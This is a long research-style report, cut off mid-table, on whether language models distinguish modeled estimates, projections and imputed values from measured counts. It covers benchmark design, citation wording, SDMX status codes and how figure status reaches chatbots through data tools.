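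But a fact-checking model can get every verdict right without identifying whether a figure was estimated or counted. One example in the 2026 paper is the claim that US unemployment fell to 3.5% in February 2020. The rate is a survey estimate, but the evidence states it as plain fact, so the model only has to match the claim to the evidence. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), a shared competition with 8,000 English claims in its task on numbers and dates, also scores the verdicts.

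*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and Andreas, 2025) tests how well a model judges its own uncertainty. Models had to estimate 178 statistics, such as the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood, by giving a range of possible values with probabilities attached. The researchers scored how close each model came and whether its confidence matched its errors. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, did about as well as an estimate based on five randomly chosen cases. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can tell modeled estimates from measured counts, because the researchers calculated every correct answer from a sample, which gives all the items much the same status.

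*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a related benchmark that mixes figures of different status. It used ten US datasets, including health surveys and FBI arrest records, to test what models know about the population. The models did poorly overall. The team treated each dataset as the truth about the country and didn't ask how it was produced. Adding that question would be a simple way to start a status test.

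Mathematica, a policy research company, tested whether models can produce survey estimates themselves. In *Trusting your LLM*, Dotter and Shao (2026) set 35 tasks using individual records from the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau survey. Many required the model to weight the answers to make the sample represent the whole population. In a summary with the same title, Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) reported that models that could run code on the data got 75% to 92% of the descriptive tasks right. When ChatGPT 5.1 could run code on the data, it got every causal task right, but not every population estimate.

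The team checked the results against validated estimates, so a model could apparently get full marks for weighting the survey correctly even if it presented the result as a headcount. Poorly labeled variables and ambiguous documentation lowered performance across models, which suggests testing status codes both with and without a key. If a model flags figures only when given the key, it may fail without it only because the code's meaning is missing.

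Tests of belief and knowledge are closer in structure, because the model has to distinguish a claim's source from its truth. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) introduced a set of such tasks, and Nguyen and Salim (2026) tried one of them on ten open models in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. In this task, the user states "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, even when X is false.

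The models were right less often when X was false, and the gap depended on the verb. The gap was 28 percentage points for "believe" and 50 for "vaguely remember", and it reversed for "seriously doubt". In many responses, the model checked whether X was true instead of answering the question. Forbidding such checks raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for verbs such as "believe" and "think". A model asked whether a figure is an estimate or a count might also check whether the number is right instead of answering. None of these tasks involves how a number was produced, but the results are a good reason to ask each question in several wordings, including the casual ones people normally use.

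The US government has commissioned a test, now being developed by NORC, that could check whether language models distinguish counts from estimates. The project request calls for questions and reference answers written with subject-matter experts. It also calls for both older and newer datasets, in case older publishing standards cause different problems. It lists accuracy, relevance and explainability as goals. Distinguishing counts from estimates would fit under any of these, but the request doesn't mention it.

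### Disputed and mixed labels

Experts disagree about some of the labels a test would need, as the justices did over census imputation in *Utah v. Evans*. At least two people who know the data should independently label every item, and the test's designers should publish how often the labelers agreed. For a disputed item, the answer key can accept either label, or a fuller description such as "a count that includes some imputed people".

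The alternative is to delete disputed items, as Aarnes and Setty did in *NumPert* with claims that fact-checkers had rated "conflicting". This makes grading easier, but it tends to leave the items whose status is most obvious. Scoring the disputed items separately would keep them in the test without affecting the main result.

Labels can also vary within a series. A technical annex from the ILO (2024) describes four models used for one set of labor statistics. One produces values for countries with at least one observation between 2004 and 2022, and another for countries with none. A third covers the pandemic year 2020, and the fourth projects 2023. The answer key therefore has to label each value separately. Where a value mixes several methods, as in PLACES, the key can label it by the step furthest from observation and also accept an answer that describes the mixture.

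A figure's status can also change over time. The IMF's 2025 growth figure for Germany was a projection in October 2025, but a later edition will replace it with an estimate based on actual data. Each test item needs a date and a data vintage, or the test will eventually mark up-to-date answers as wrong.

### Can language models do the grading?

Grading is simple when the question asks for a figure's status, such as "modeled" or "measured", because the model can choose from a fixed list and ordinary software can read the choice. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), which tested whether models can tell uncertainty in the data from their own, graded uncertainty labels this way. A manual check of 100 responses found that the software had read every uncertainty label correctly.

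Unprompted statements that a figure is an estimate are harder to grade, because they can appear anywhere in an answer and in many wordings. A search for the word "estimate" would wrongly accept "this is an exact count, not an estimate". People can grade a few hundred answers, but a large test will probably need a language model as the judge.

Language-model judges agree fairly well with people on similar tasks. When a language model sorted the reasoning in Nguyen and Salim's experiment into categories, its agreement with the researchers' own labels was 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), four language models graded the same 250 responses, and their agreement was 0.867, also out of 1. One judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with people's ratings of the same responses. *MetaFaith* (2025) is the closest precedent because its judge rated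 how decisive an answer sounds. The researchers chose the combination of judge and prompt after comparing several of each with human ratings. None of these judges had to find status flags, so a new test would need its own comparison with human graders.

Even a fairly good judge changes the score. Suppose it misses 10% of real flags and sees a flag in 5% of the answers that have none. The selective model's true balanced accuracy of 80% would then come out as

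50% + (0.90 − 0.05) × (80% − 50%) = 75.5%

Such errors pull every model's score toward 50%. They make good models look worse but don't change the ranking, as long as the judge makes them equally often for every model and for both kinds of figure.

The ranking could be wrong if the judge knows which numbers are modeled. A judge that recognizes an asthma rate as a PLACES figure may read "about 9%" as an acknowledgment that the number is modeled, though the phrase wouldn't tell a reader that. The designers should therefore hide the answer key from the judge and ask only whether the answer presents the number as modeled or measured, or leaves this unclear. Software can then compare the judge's reply with the key. Replacing the place name and the number with placeholders would make the figure harder to recognize.

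### Items memorized in training

If the designers publish the questions and answers, later models may train on them. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. A model that has seen the answers could label figures correctly in the test and still omit the labels elsewhere.

Relying on memory is fair when the model answers without tools, because the test is meant to find out what it learned about published figures. It is a problem if the model has memorized the test itself, so designers can keep some items private and add figures that agencies released after the model's training ended. A much lower score on the private items than on the public ones would suggest that the model had memorized the public ones.

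Another solution is to use new statistics. Renda and colleagues filtered their datasets by randomly chosen conditions, so the results were unlikely to appear in any training text. Someone building a status test could filter death registrations the same way to produce unpublished counts, then run a small statistical model to produce matching estimates. Dotter and Shao also ran their tasks without giving the models any data, mainly to check for memorized answers. The equivalent for the paired tables is to remove the status column and ask again. If the model still labels the figures correctly more often than chance, it is using something other than the status code.

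## How should an answer word and cite a figure of each kind?

Statistical agencies and regulators have written detailed rules for describing uncertain figures. The rules are meant for researchers, government statisticians and press officers, but most would work just as well for a chatbot's answers.

### What the standards require, and of whom

The rules for reporting health statistics were a response to missing data. WHO's 2016 statistics report used 35 health indicators, and for more than half of them, fewer than 75% of countries had data (Stevens, Hogan and Boerma, *Improving reporting of health estimates*, 2016). WHO and others fill such gaps with statistical models. A working group that WHO convened in 2014 wrote an 18-item checklist for researchers who publish these modeled estimates. Stevens, Alkema and colleagues (2016) published it as *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health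 Estimates Reporting*, known as GATHER.

Under GATHER, researchers must describe their data and every step of the analysis, give a numerical measure of uncertainty, state which sources of error it includes, and discuss any modeling assumptions that affect how to interpret the results. The guidelines apply to studies that combine several sources to describe past or current health in several populations. PLACES appears to qualify, but single-survey reports and projections don't. A study that follows GATHER should include an interval, but the guidelines set no rules for people who quote its figures, so they don't require a chatbot to repeat the interval.

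The UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics* (2025) requires producers of official statistics to summarize how uncertainty may affect the use of their estimates, in "qualifying words, numbers or graphics". Separate standards apply to all public bodies when they use figures in press releases, speeches or social media posts. These bodies must not place undue certainty on a figure, and they must explain its key limitations and say where it comes from. Private AI companies have no such duty, although anyone can adopt the Code voluntarily. A chatbot on a UK government website would probably have to meet the standards for public bodies, since they cover any form of public communication.

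*Guidance on the Standards for the Public Use of Statistics* (2025), from the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, asks people who quote a figure to consider how statisticians produced it and whether that affects its interpretation. It also suggests imagining which sentence a journalist would quote and checking that it wouldn't mislead readers on its own. That is good advice for chatbots, because people often copy only one sentence of an answer.

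The Government Statistical Service's *Communicating quality, uncertainty and change* (2018), which advises British government statisticians, is the most useful source for specific wording. It recommends using the word "estimates" throughout a publication, and "provisional" in titles and commentary for figures that are due for revision. It also recommends putting limitations that strongly affect what readers can conclude at the start, not in a footnote. Phrases such as "exercise caution" are not enough by themselves, because they don't tell readers what they can do with the numbers. One of its example sentences, from the Department for Transport, gives the number of people killed in drink-drive accidents in 2016 as between 220 and 250, with a central estimate of 230.

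Agencies don't always follow this advice. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) reported only "some improvement" in how producers explain uncertainty. The regulator's earlier review, *What we found* (2022), identified data tables as a particular weakness. Many tables did not label their figures as estimates, even when the accompanying report did.

### The parts of a full citation

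A full citation has six parts. WHO's 2022 estimate of excess deaths has all of them:

| Part | Example | Can a one-line answer leave it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 14.9 million excess deaths | No |
| Period described | 2020 and 2021 | No |
| Status | modeled estimate | No, though for a count a verb such as "recorded" is enough |
| Producer | WHO | Only if a link identifies it and no other producer has a competing figure |
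| Vintage | May 2022 edition | Yes, unless the figure is provisional, projected or since revised |
| Interval | 13.3 million to 16.6 million | Yes, unless it is wide or could change the answer |

An answer could say, "In May 2022, WHO used a statistical model to estimate that there were 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 million to 16.6 million." A shorter answer could leave out the range, but it should keep the date of the estimate because WHO has since revised the series.

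Naming the producer matters most when estimates differ. If an answer says data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 without naming the IEA, the reader has no hint that another estimate is about 788. Giving both the period and the vintage could also help a user notice when a chatbot has confused the survey year with the release year, as chatbots often did in the federal pilot on PLACES.

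Official standards allow writers to put details elsewhere. The Census Bureau's *Minimal Information to Accompany Any Report of Survey or Census Data*, an archived standard, lists many details, including question wording and sample size, but the Bureau can meet it by pointing to a source that gives them. The Government Statistical Service accepts that a tweet can't explain uncertainty in detail, and says the tweet should always include a link. But a link is a poor substitute for saying whether a number was modeled or counted, because readers have no reason to follow it unless something in the answer suggests that the number wasn't simply counted.

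### A careless sentence for each kind

The sentences on the left get the number right but misstate or hide how someone arrived at it.

| Status | Careless | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Measured count | COVID-19 killed 1,813,188 people in 2020. | Countries had reported 1,813,188 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2020. |
| Survey estimate | UK unemployment was 3.9% in summer 2019. | The UK statistics office estimated from a survey that unemployment was 3.9% in June to August 2019. |
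| Imputed value | Census takers counted 281.4 million people in the US in 2000. | The Census Bureau's total for 2000 was 281.4 million people, about 1.2 million of them imputed. |
| Modeled estimate | In 2022, 9.0% of adults in Miami-Dade County had asthma. | CDC estimates with a statistical model that 9.0% of adults in Miami-Dade County had asthma in 2022. |
| Provisional figure | The pandemic killed 3 million people in 2020. | In May 2021, WHO's preliminary estimate was that the pandemic had killed at least 3 million people in 2020. |
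| Projection | Germany's economy grew by 0.2% in 2025. | In October 2025, the IMF projected that Germany's economy would grow by 0.2% that year. |

The count of COVID-19 deaths needs the word "reported" because it leaves out deaths that nobody diagnosed, but calling it "estimated" would be wrong. Other counts also need a definition. *Uncertainty in official statistics* (2024), an article about the UK regulator's work, notes that a death total depends on whether statisticians use the date of death or the date of registration.

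In the imputed example, only a small share of the people in the total were imputed. If the whole value is imputed, as it is for countries that reported no unemployment rate to the ILO, the answer should say so: "The ILO filled in this rate because the country did not report one."

Most of the better versions put the figure's status in the main verb, which is harder to drop than an adjective such as "projected". The status is therefore probably more likely to be kept when the figure is copied, though this has not been tested.

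### Figures the language model calculates itself

Suppose someone asks for a county's death rate and no agency has published one. The language model finds 1,200 registered deaths and a projected population of 410,000:

1,200 / 410,000 × 100,000 ≈ 292.7 deaths per 100,000 people

If the population turns out to be 3% larger, or 422,300, the rate falls to 284.2, though the number of deaths hasn't changed. A rate can't be more certain than the population figure it uses, so the answer should not present this one as measured. An archived Census Bureau standard includes population estimates and projections among the figures that come from models.

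The answer also has to make clear that the model did the division. The Census Bureau's *Supporting Document A* tells people who make their own estimates from its tables to cite the Bureau as the source of the original data only. "According to the Census Bureau, the death rate is 292.7" would credit the Bureau with a number it never published. A better answer would be "About 293 deaths per 100,000 people, calculated for this answer from 1,200 registered deaths and a projected population of 410,000." It would then name the source of each input, so that the reader can redo the calculation when a new population figure comes out.

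The projection determines how to label the rate, but it may not be the largest source of uncertainty. As a record of one year, 1,200 deaths is exact. But someone who wants to know the underlying risk has to allow for chance, because the number of deaths would vary from year to year even if the risk stayed the same. The usual approximation for the 95% margin is

1.96 × √1,200 ≈ 68 deaths, or 5.7%

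This is nearly twice the 3% error in the population. The UK Department for Transport applied the same reasoning to road deaths, which fell from 1,799 to 1,710 in the year to June 2017. Both numbers are counts of reported deaths, but the department said natural variation probably explained the 5% fall.

If 3% is also a 95% margin, and the two errors are unrelated, the margin for the rate is

√(5.7² + 3.0²) ≈ 6.4%, or about 19 deaths per 100,000

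The language model should do this calculation instead of leaving it to the reader. In *Having Confidence in My Confidence Intervals*, Triedman, Sarathy and colleagues (2025) watched 15 people with data science experience analyze Wikipedia traffic figures that had noise added to protect privacy. The participants readily used simple measures of uncertainty but struggled to combine them across several figures. The study is small, but most chatbot users have less training than its participants.

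A chatbot that finds estimates of 485 and 788 terawatt-hours might report their average, 636.5. GATHER treats any method of combining data into an estimate for a population as a model, and the same reasoning applies outside health. The average would therefore be the chatbot's own modeled estimate, and a bad one, because only one of the two inputs includes cryptocurrency mining. Giving both published figures with their definitions is more useful.

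### What the wording does to readers

Agencies often worry that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), with 4,249 people in four online experiments and 1,531 readers of the BBC News website.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave the number of unemployed people only as "an estimated 1,484,000". A second added a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third instead added a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the three topics, average trust in the number was 4.52 without either addition, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the drop with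 the sentence was statistically significant.

The team then combined all four online experiments. The table shows the differences from a text without added uncertainty, in standard deviations:

| Added wording | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Sentence saying the figure is uncertain | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

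Readers trusted a number much less when they read a vague statement that it was uncertain than when they saw a range. The difference in trust in the source was small, and close to zero for ranges.

Adding a single word such as "estimated" or "around" barely changed how uncertain a number seemed to readers. In the third experiment, people who read that unemployment had fallen "by an estimated 116,000" considered the number no more uncertain than did people who read "by 116,000". "Around" made no difference in the fourth experiment, which used migration figures. On the BBC site, readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Only the version with the range made the rate seem significantly more uncertain than the bare number did, and neither addition reduced trust. But these readers already thought highly of the statisticians, so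 the result may not apply to a more skeptical audience.

This research suggests that many readers pass over the words that official advice recommends for signalling uncertainty. The Government Statistical Service recommends "estimates", and the regulator's 2022 review recommends "around", "nearly" and "about", even though it refers to the research. The words are accurate and don't seem to harm trust.

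The experiments measured how certain and trustworthy people found a figure, but not whether they thought anyone had counted it, so they don't show whether "estimated" tells readers how statisticians arrived at the number. A reader could understand that unemployment is an estimate and still consider it reliable. An answer that names the method, such as "CDC estimates with a statistical model", is less likely to be misunderstood than one that only adds "estimated".

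In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. On a seven-point scale, adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points, and adding a sentence about uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points.

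Their second study comes closer to testing a status flag. Among 2,309 people in the UK, some read that there had been about 555 deaths a day in the past week, and others that about 591 a day were "expected" in the coming week. With no range or warning given, people rated the projection as slightly more uncertain than the current figure (3.99 against 3.72 out of 7), but no less trustworthy. Readers seem to notice when a number is about the future, but the two texts gave different death tolls, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

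Averages can also hide people who react badly to a range. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies of environmental risk in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

All these texts resembled news reports or public information. A reader who sees a range in a chatbot's answer might attribute the uncertainty to the agency's data or to the chatbot's memory. Naming the agency in the same phrase, as in "CDC's range is", makes clear that the uncertainty is in the agency's figure.

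### When a flag changes the conclusion

Constant qualifiers lengthen an answer and can make its warnings less useful. The better sentence about asthma in Miami-Dade is seven words longer than the careless one, so ten such figures would add 70 words to an answer. The UK regulator also found that statisticians used loose warnings so often that the warnings could "become lost", and that vague ones could lead people to reject statistics they could safely have used. The National Academies' *Principles and Practices for a Federal Statistical Agency* (2021) similarly states that error in statistics "does not mean the data are wrong".

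These are good reasons to avoid vague warnings and blanket hedging, but weaker reasons to omit a figure's status. An answer can avoid much of the extra length by stating a shared status once, for example by introducing ten county percentages as "CDC's modeled estimates for 2022". If a list mixes actual and projected figures, the answer should label each projection. Counts should not be labeled "estimated", because the word is useful only if some figures lack it.

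The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology suggests asking whether a problem in the data matters "for the decision at hand". By that test, an answer can leave out many details. Someone who wonders whether asthma is common in Miami-Dade learns the same thing from 9.0% whether CDC modeled or counted it. But two years of PLACES values could mislead a county official who wants to know whether an asthma program worked, even if the answer calls them modeled. The answer should say that the figures can't show whether a local program worked. *Uncertainty in official statistics* recommends this kind of practical advice over general caution.

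A chatbot often doesn't know what decision the user faces, so it makes sense to briefly label every modeled or projected figure as such and to add a range or an explanation only when the question calls for one. Comparisons usually call for one. The BBC article reported that unemployment "unexpectedly rose" from 3.8% to 3.9%, but a range of 3.7% to 4.1% around the new figure gives little support for saying that it rose. An answer should also interpret the range, with something like "too close to tell whether it rose", because when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, readers' sense of how uncertain the number was didn't clearly change.

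Very imprecise figures need a range whatever the question. Statisticians often measure precision by dividing an estimate's standard error by the estimate. Under the Census Bureau's *Statistical Quality Standard F1*, a product has a serious problem if this ratio exceeds 30% for most of its key estimates. With a ratio of 30%, an estimate of 10% has a 95% interval from about 4% to 16%. The UK's main earnings survey withholds any estimate with a ratio above 20%.

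An answer may need to say whether a figure is modeled or counted even when it can leave out the range. For example, if someone asks whether the pandemic caused more than 10 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, the answer can omit WHO's 2022 range because all of it is above 10 million. But countries reported only about 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths for those years, so a chatbot would answer no if it used that count and yes if it used the modeled estimate. The user can make sense of either answer only if it says whether the figure is reported deaths or modeled excess deaths.

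## How can a figure's status travel with it through databases and tools?

A language model can reliably describe a figure's status only if that information is available when it writes the answer. Many statistical databases already store the status as a short code beside each value. But the code helps readers only if every program between the database and the answer keeps it and interprets it correctly.

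### What the codes mean

The international SDMX standard has a field called observation status and a recommended list of codes to put in it. Five of them bear directly on how a number came to be:

| Code | Official name | When an agency uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Normal value | no special qualification applies |
| E | Estimated value | the agency that sends the data estimated the value |
| I | Value imputed by a receiving agency | the agency that receives the data filled a gap |
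| F | Forecast value | the value is for a time still in the future |
| P | Provisional value | the agency used its standard method but expects to revise the result |

The SDMX codes E and I differ in who made the estimate, a distinction SDMX clarified in 2019. Suppose a national statistics office has no unemployment rate for 2021. If the office fills the gap with a regression and sends the result to the ILO, the value gets an E. If the office leaves the year blank and the ILO runs the same regression, the value gets an I. Readers can tell from an I that the country didn't report the number, but they can't tell from either code what method was used.

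The codes also don't match the ordinary meaning of their names. The 2000 census total includes imputed people, but I (imputed) would be the wrong code for it because the Census Bureau did the imputation itself. The IMF's figure of 0.2% growth for Germany in 2025 was clearly an F (forecast) when the IMF published it. WHO's baseline of expected deaths for 2021 fits neither E (estimated) nor F, because it describes what the year would have been like without the pandemic.

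None of the codes means "counted". Code A, for a normal value, can mark a total of registered deaths or an unemployment rate from a routine survey. Code E covers values calculated for past years, early figures based on incomplete data, and experimental or low-quality data. CDC's PLACES percentages could plausibly get an E because they come from an estimation method, or an A because they are the normal output of an established program. A language model that reads an A can safely leave out "projected", but it can't conclude that the value was counted.

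Some values qualify for two codes. An early estimate that the agency expects to revise is both E and P, and a database with room for only one code has to drop one of them. SDMX acknowledges that its list mixes different concepts for practical and historical reasons.

### When the code is missing

In an SDMX database where the status field is optional, software can read a missing code as A.

In the earlier example of Norvale, an invented district, a statistical model estimated 412 deaths in 2023. The national office publishes the value with an E, for estimated. An analyst exports the district, year and number of deaths to a spreadsheet, without the status column. Another organization loads the spreadsheet into a database where status is optional, and its software reads the blank as A, for a normal value. A chatbot that queries this database receives 412 with an A and answers that 412 people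 died. All the software followed the rules, but nothing in the second database shows that the number is an estimate.

The same thing can happen to many values at once. Suppose a database has 850 normal values and 150 estimates, and a transfer strips the codes from 40% of each. That leaves 340 normal values and 60 estimates without a code. If the software reads every blank as A, the database will show

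850 + 60 = 910 normal values

About 6.6% of these are really estimates, and only 90 of the original 150 estimates still have their label.

The November 2025 version of the list added two codes that could prevent this: _U, for a value whose status is unknown, and X, for a value from an outside organization that didn't supply a status. If the software marked the 400 blanks as _U, the database would have 510 normal values and 90 estimates, all correctly labeled. But the other 40% of the database would have no known status, even though most of those values were normal.

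That burden may explain why the old default survives. SDMX's announcement of the new codes, *Version 2.3 of CL_OBS_STATUS Released*, says users can still read a blank as A. This makes sense for a statistician who knows the dataset and can look up its methods. A chatbot's user usually can't, so a tool that supplies data to a language model should treat a blank as "unknown".

### One letter, several meanings

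A code that survives the transfer can still mislead if the next program looks it up in the wrong list. Since 27 January 2025, Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, has used e, f, i and p much as SDMX uses the capital letters. The i replaced s, which Eurostat had used to mark its own estimates. Someone who finds an s in an old download and checks the SDMX list will read that the value was affected by a "strike and other special events".

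Eurostat uses a separate set of capital-letter codes for confidentiality. A lowercase p means provisional, while a capital P marks information under a confidentiality agreement. Eurostat keeps the two sets in different fields, so they cause confusion only if software merges the fields and ignores case.

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) once used a very different system. Eionet's *Flags (for obsStatus)* (2014) reproduces an FAO list from 2013 with 62 entries, and several of its letters conflict with SDMX:

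| Letter | SDMX, 2025 | Eurostat, since January 2025 | FAO, 2013 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | forecast | forecast | begins several codes for estimates, such as Fu for "UN estimates" |
| I | imputed by the receiving agency | calculated by Eurostat or another receiving agency | country data reported by international bodies |
| O | missing value | not used | official data |
| P | provisional | provisional (small p) | provisional official data |
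| Q | missing because suppressed | not used | a type of official data |

The conflicting meanings of O could do the most damage, because software that applied the SDMX meaning to an FAO file would treat official data as missing. If the software interpreted the first letter of Fu as "forecast", it would classify an estimate of past production as a prediction.

FAO's old list was more precise than SDMX in some ways, with separate codes for data that a computer calculated, data that followed a trend and data from an imputation method. Converting all of these codes to E would make the file compatible with other databases but remove the information about the method. The list is too old to show how FAO labels its data today, but it applies to archived downloads, and language models may have learned it along with the newer lists.

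A tool can avoid most of these conflicts by sending the model the code, the name of the list it comes from, and its meaning in words, such as "estimated by the national statistics office". This adds only a few words, and the model no longer has to work out which agency's E or I it has received.

### What reaches the language model

A chatbot that queries a database can receive a figure's status code along with its value, whereas a number recalled from training comes without a code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connected the chatbot to the databases in the federal pilot, can carry the status code like any other field, but only if the server's developer includes it in the results.

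*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) gives an example from the World Bank in which the server sent no status with a figure. A user asked a chatbot for the Philippines' economic growth in 2024, and it queried the Bank's development indicators. The server returned the country, the year, an identifier, an empty note and the value 5.69201612823412. The chatbot answered that growth "is projected to be 5.69%", although Solatorio treats the value as the official figure for the year. The model may have picked up "projected" from text written before 2024. This single example shows that a model can add a wrong status as well as omit a right one, but not how common such mistakes are.

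Agencies are building their own servers. The Census Bureau has published one, though FedScoop reported that it didn't yet cover all of the Bureau's data. A status field is easiest to add now, before other developers write software that depends on the existing fields.

The IMF's StatGPT uses a language model only to translate a question into a database query. The official database then supplies the number, so the user gets the exact published figure every time, according to Tebrake and colleagues. Choosing the right database is part of the task. In IMF slides titled *StatGPT*, Hurree Gobin (2024) shows 15 possible sources for a request about US growth and inflation, including the Bureau of Economic Analysis and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook*. For the current year, the user could get an official estimate for the quarters so far from the Bureau, or a projection for the whole year from the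 *Outlook*.

The slides present StatGPT together with SDMX, so a status code could reach the model in a standard field. In its summary of the system, the IMF promises exact figures and calls for better metadata (the information that describes a dataset), but doesn't mention showing users a figure's status.

Google's Data Commons combines public datasets from many agencies and offers an MCP server. Its records can include the source and measurement method for a whole series. This works well for a dataset such as PLACES, where every value comes from the same kind of model, but less well for the ILO's modeled unemployment series, where the value for one year can be a survey result and the value for another can be imputed. A chatbot that retrieves the method also has to include it in its answer.

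*AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data* (Hoppe, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) recommends that federal agencies return supporting information with every query, such as variable descriptions, units and update times. Its examples do not include status, but SDMX is one of the formats it suggests. It also cites a US law that requires agencies to publish machine-readable data "while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost". A download that drops the status column arguably falls short of this requirement, because it no longer shows whether a figure of 412 deaths was estimated or registered.

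Hoppe and colleagues propose that agencies test chatbots on ordinary statistical questions, improve the metadata for one or two datasets, and test again. If the graders also recorded whether each answer gave the figure's status, the before-and-after comparison would show how much a status field helps.

### Sending expert notes with the data

Brock Webb built and tested the Open Census MCP Server, which supplies American Community Survey figures with their margins of error and short notes on how to interpret them. The project is independent, and the Census Bureau doesn't endorse it.

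Webb's notes contain advice that an experienced statistician might give a colleague. One explains when an estimate is too imprecise for most uses. The survey's margins of error are for 90% intervals, so dividing a margin by 1.645 gives the standard error. The note calls an estimate unreliable if the standard error is more than 40% of the estimate. Suppose a small county has a poverty rate of 20%, plus or minus 15 percentage points:

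15 / 1.645 ≈ 9.1 points

9.1 / 20 ≈ 46%

A chatbot with this note can warn the user against relying on the 20%. Three other notes concern imputation. According to one, the survey publishes the share of imputed answers for every characteristic.

In *Pragmatics as Point-of-Decision Expert Judgment for Federal Statistical Data*, Webb (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 39 questions. Fifteen were routine, such as one asking for the median household income in Cook County, Illinois. The other 24 were harder, and some had no good answer. One asked for monthly employment data, which the survey doesn't produce.

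Claude could query the survey's data in all three conditions. In the first, it had no other help. In the second, it also received the five passages from Census Bureau handbooks that a search program rated most similar to the question. In the third, Claude had to consult Webb's 36 notes before fetching any data. The passages and the notes drew on the same three handbooks, which total 354 pages.

Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google graded the answers in anonymous pairs. As Open Census MCP Server's *CQS Evaluation Pipeline* (2026) explains, each company's model graded every pair six times, three times in each order:

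39 questions × 3 pairs × 3 graders × 6 passes = 2,106 gradings

The graders scored five qualities from 0 to 2, including how well an answer communicated uncertainty.

Open Census MCP Server's *RAG Ablation Findings* (2026) still lists uncertainty scores from an earlier run. Claude scored 0.39 out of 2 without help, 1.09 with retrieved passages and 1.55 with expert notes. The comparison was unfair because Claude could query the data only when it had the notes. With retrieved passages, 33 of its 39 answers sent the user to the Census Bureau's website.

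In *ADR-011*, a record of the correction, Webb (2026) set aside all results from the first run. He also found that the data tool attached expert notes to every result, so giving Claude the tool in all three conditions would have leaked the notes into the two that were meant to exclude them. For the new run, he removed the notes from those two conditions. The table combines the first run's scores with the corrected averages from the project's *Numbers Registry* (2026).

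| Score out of 2 | No help | Retrieved passages | Expert notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, first run (set aside) | 0.39 | 1.09 | 1.55 |
| Average of five qualities, first run (set aside) | 0.77 | 1.43 | 1.61 |
| Average of five qualities, corrected run | 0.99 | 1.14 | 1.53 |

With equal access to the data, the passages raised the average score by 0.15 points instead of 0.66. The advantage of the notes over the passages grew from 0.18 to 0.38.

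Webb gives the corrected results for uncertainty as effect sizes, calculated as the average improvement divided by the standard deviation of the improvements across questions. The effect size was 1.35 for notes compared with no help, 1.04 for notes compared with passages, and 0.42 for passages compared with no help. If the improvements followed a bell curve, the notes would have raised the uncertainty score on about 91% of questions compared with no help and about 85% compared with passages. The finished paper, Webb's *Pragmatics* (2026), reports the same effect sizes for the notes.

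Webb explains the difference by saying that a few well-chosen judgments are more useful than a large collection of text. But Claude received about the same amount of text in both cases, averaging 16,106 characters of notes and 16,026 characters of passages per question. The notes may have been more relevant, but the instructions also differed. Claude had to consult the notes first, while it was told to use the passages "where applicable". A fairer test of the notes would also require Claude to study the passages.

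The grading also casts doubt on the size of the effect. Answers written with the notes were 37% longer than those written with the passages, and language-model graders can favor long answers. Webb built the server, wrote the notes, and designed the test himself, and no human expert graded the answers. He acknowledges both limitations and plans a review by Census specialists.

The result is still relevant to whether models tell estimates from counts, because the graders scored how answers handled uncertainty. Under the rubric in the paper's *Appendices*, an answer gets 0 if it presents estimates as exact counts and 2 if it gives the margin of error at the correct confidence level and assesses how reliable the estimate is. Claude therefore probably presented fewer survey estimates as counts when it had the notes. But nearly all the questions called for survey estimates, so a model that called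 every number an estimate would have lost almost no points. Adding questions about registered deaths or other measured counts would show whether a model with the notes distinguishes estimates from counts or only hedges more.

Each answer cost about 11 cents with notes like these and 3 cents without help. Webb estimated that writing the first 35 notes took a few days, and they cover only one survey. A status code is much less informative, but an agency can attach one to millions of values automatically. The two work well together, with the code identifying an imputed value and the note explaining what users can safely do with it.

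### Checking each number before it appears

A model can receive the right value and still miscopy it. Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, designed Proof-Carrying Numbers to catch such errors before the reader sees the answer. The server sends the model a record for each value, which he calls a claim:

claim = (identifier, indicator, place, time, value, unit, metadata)

A claim about the Philippines might contain the identifier clm_7ef6, the indicator GDP growth, the place PHL, the year 2024, the value 5.7 and the unit %. The metadata can include the dataset's version.

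When the model writes its answer, it must put each number in a tag with the identifier of the claim it came from. The program that displays the answer looks up the claim and compares the two numbers. Developers choose which of four rules the program may use:

| Rule | The number passes if | Example |
|---|---|---|
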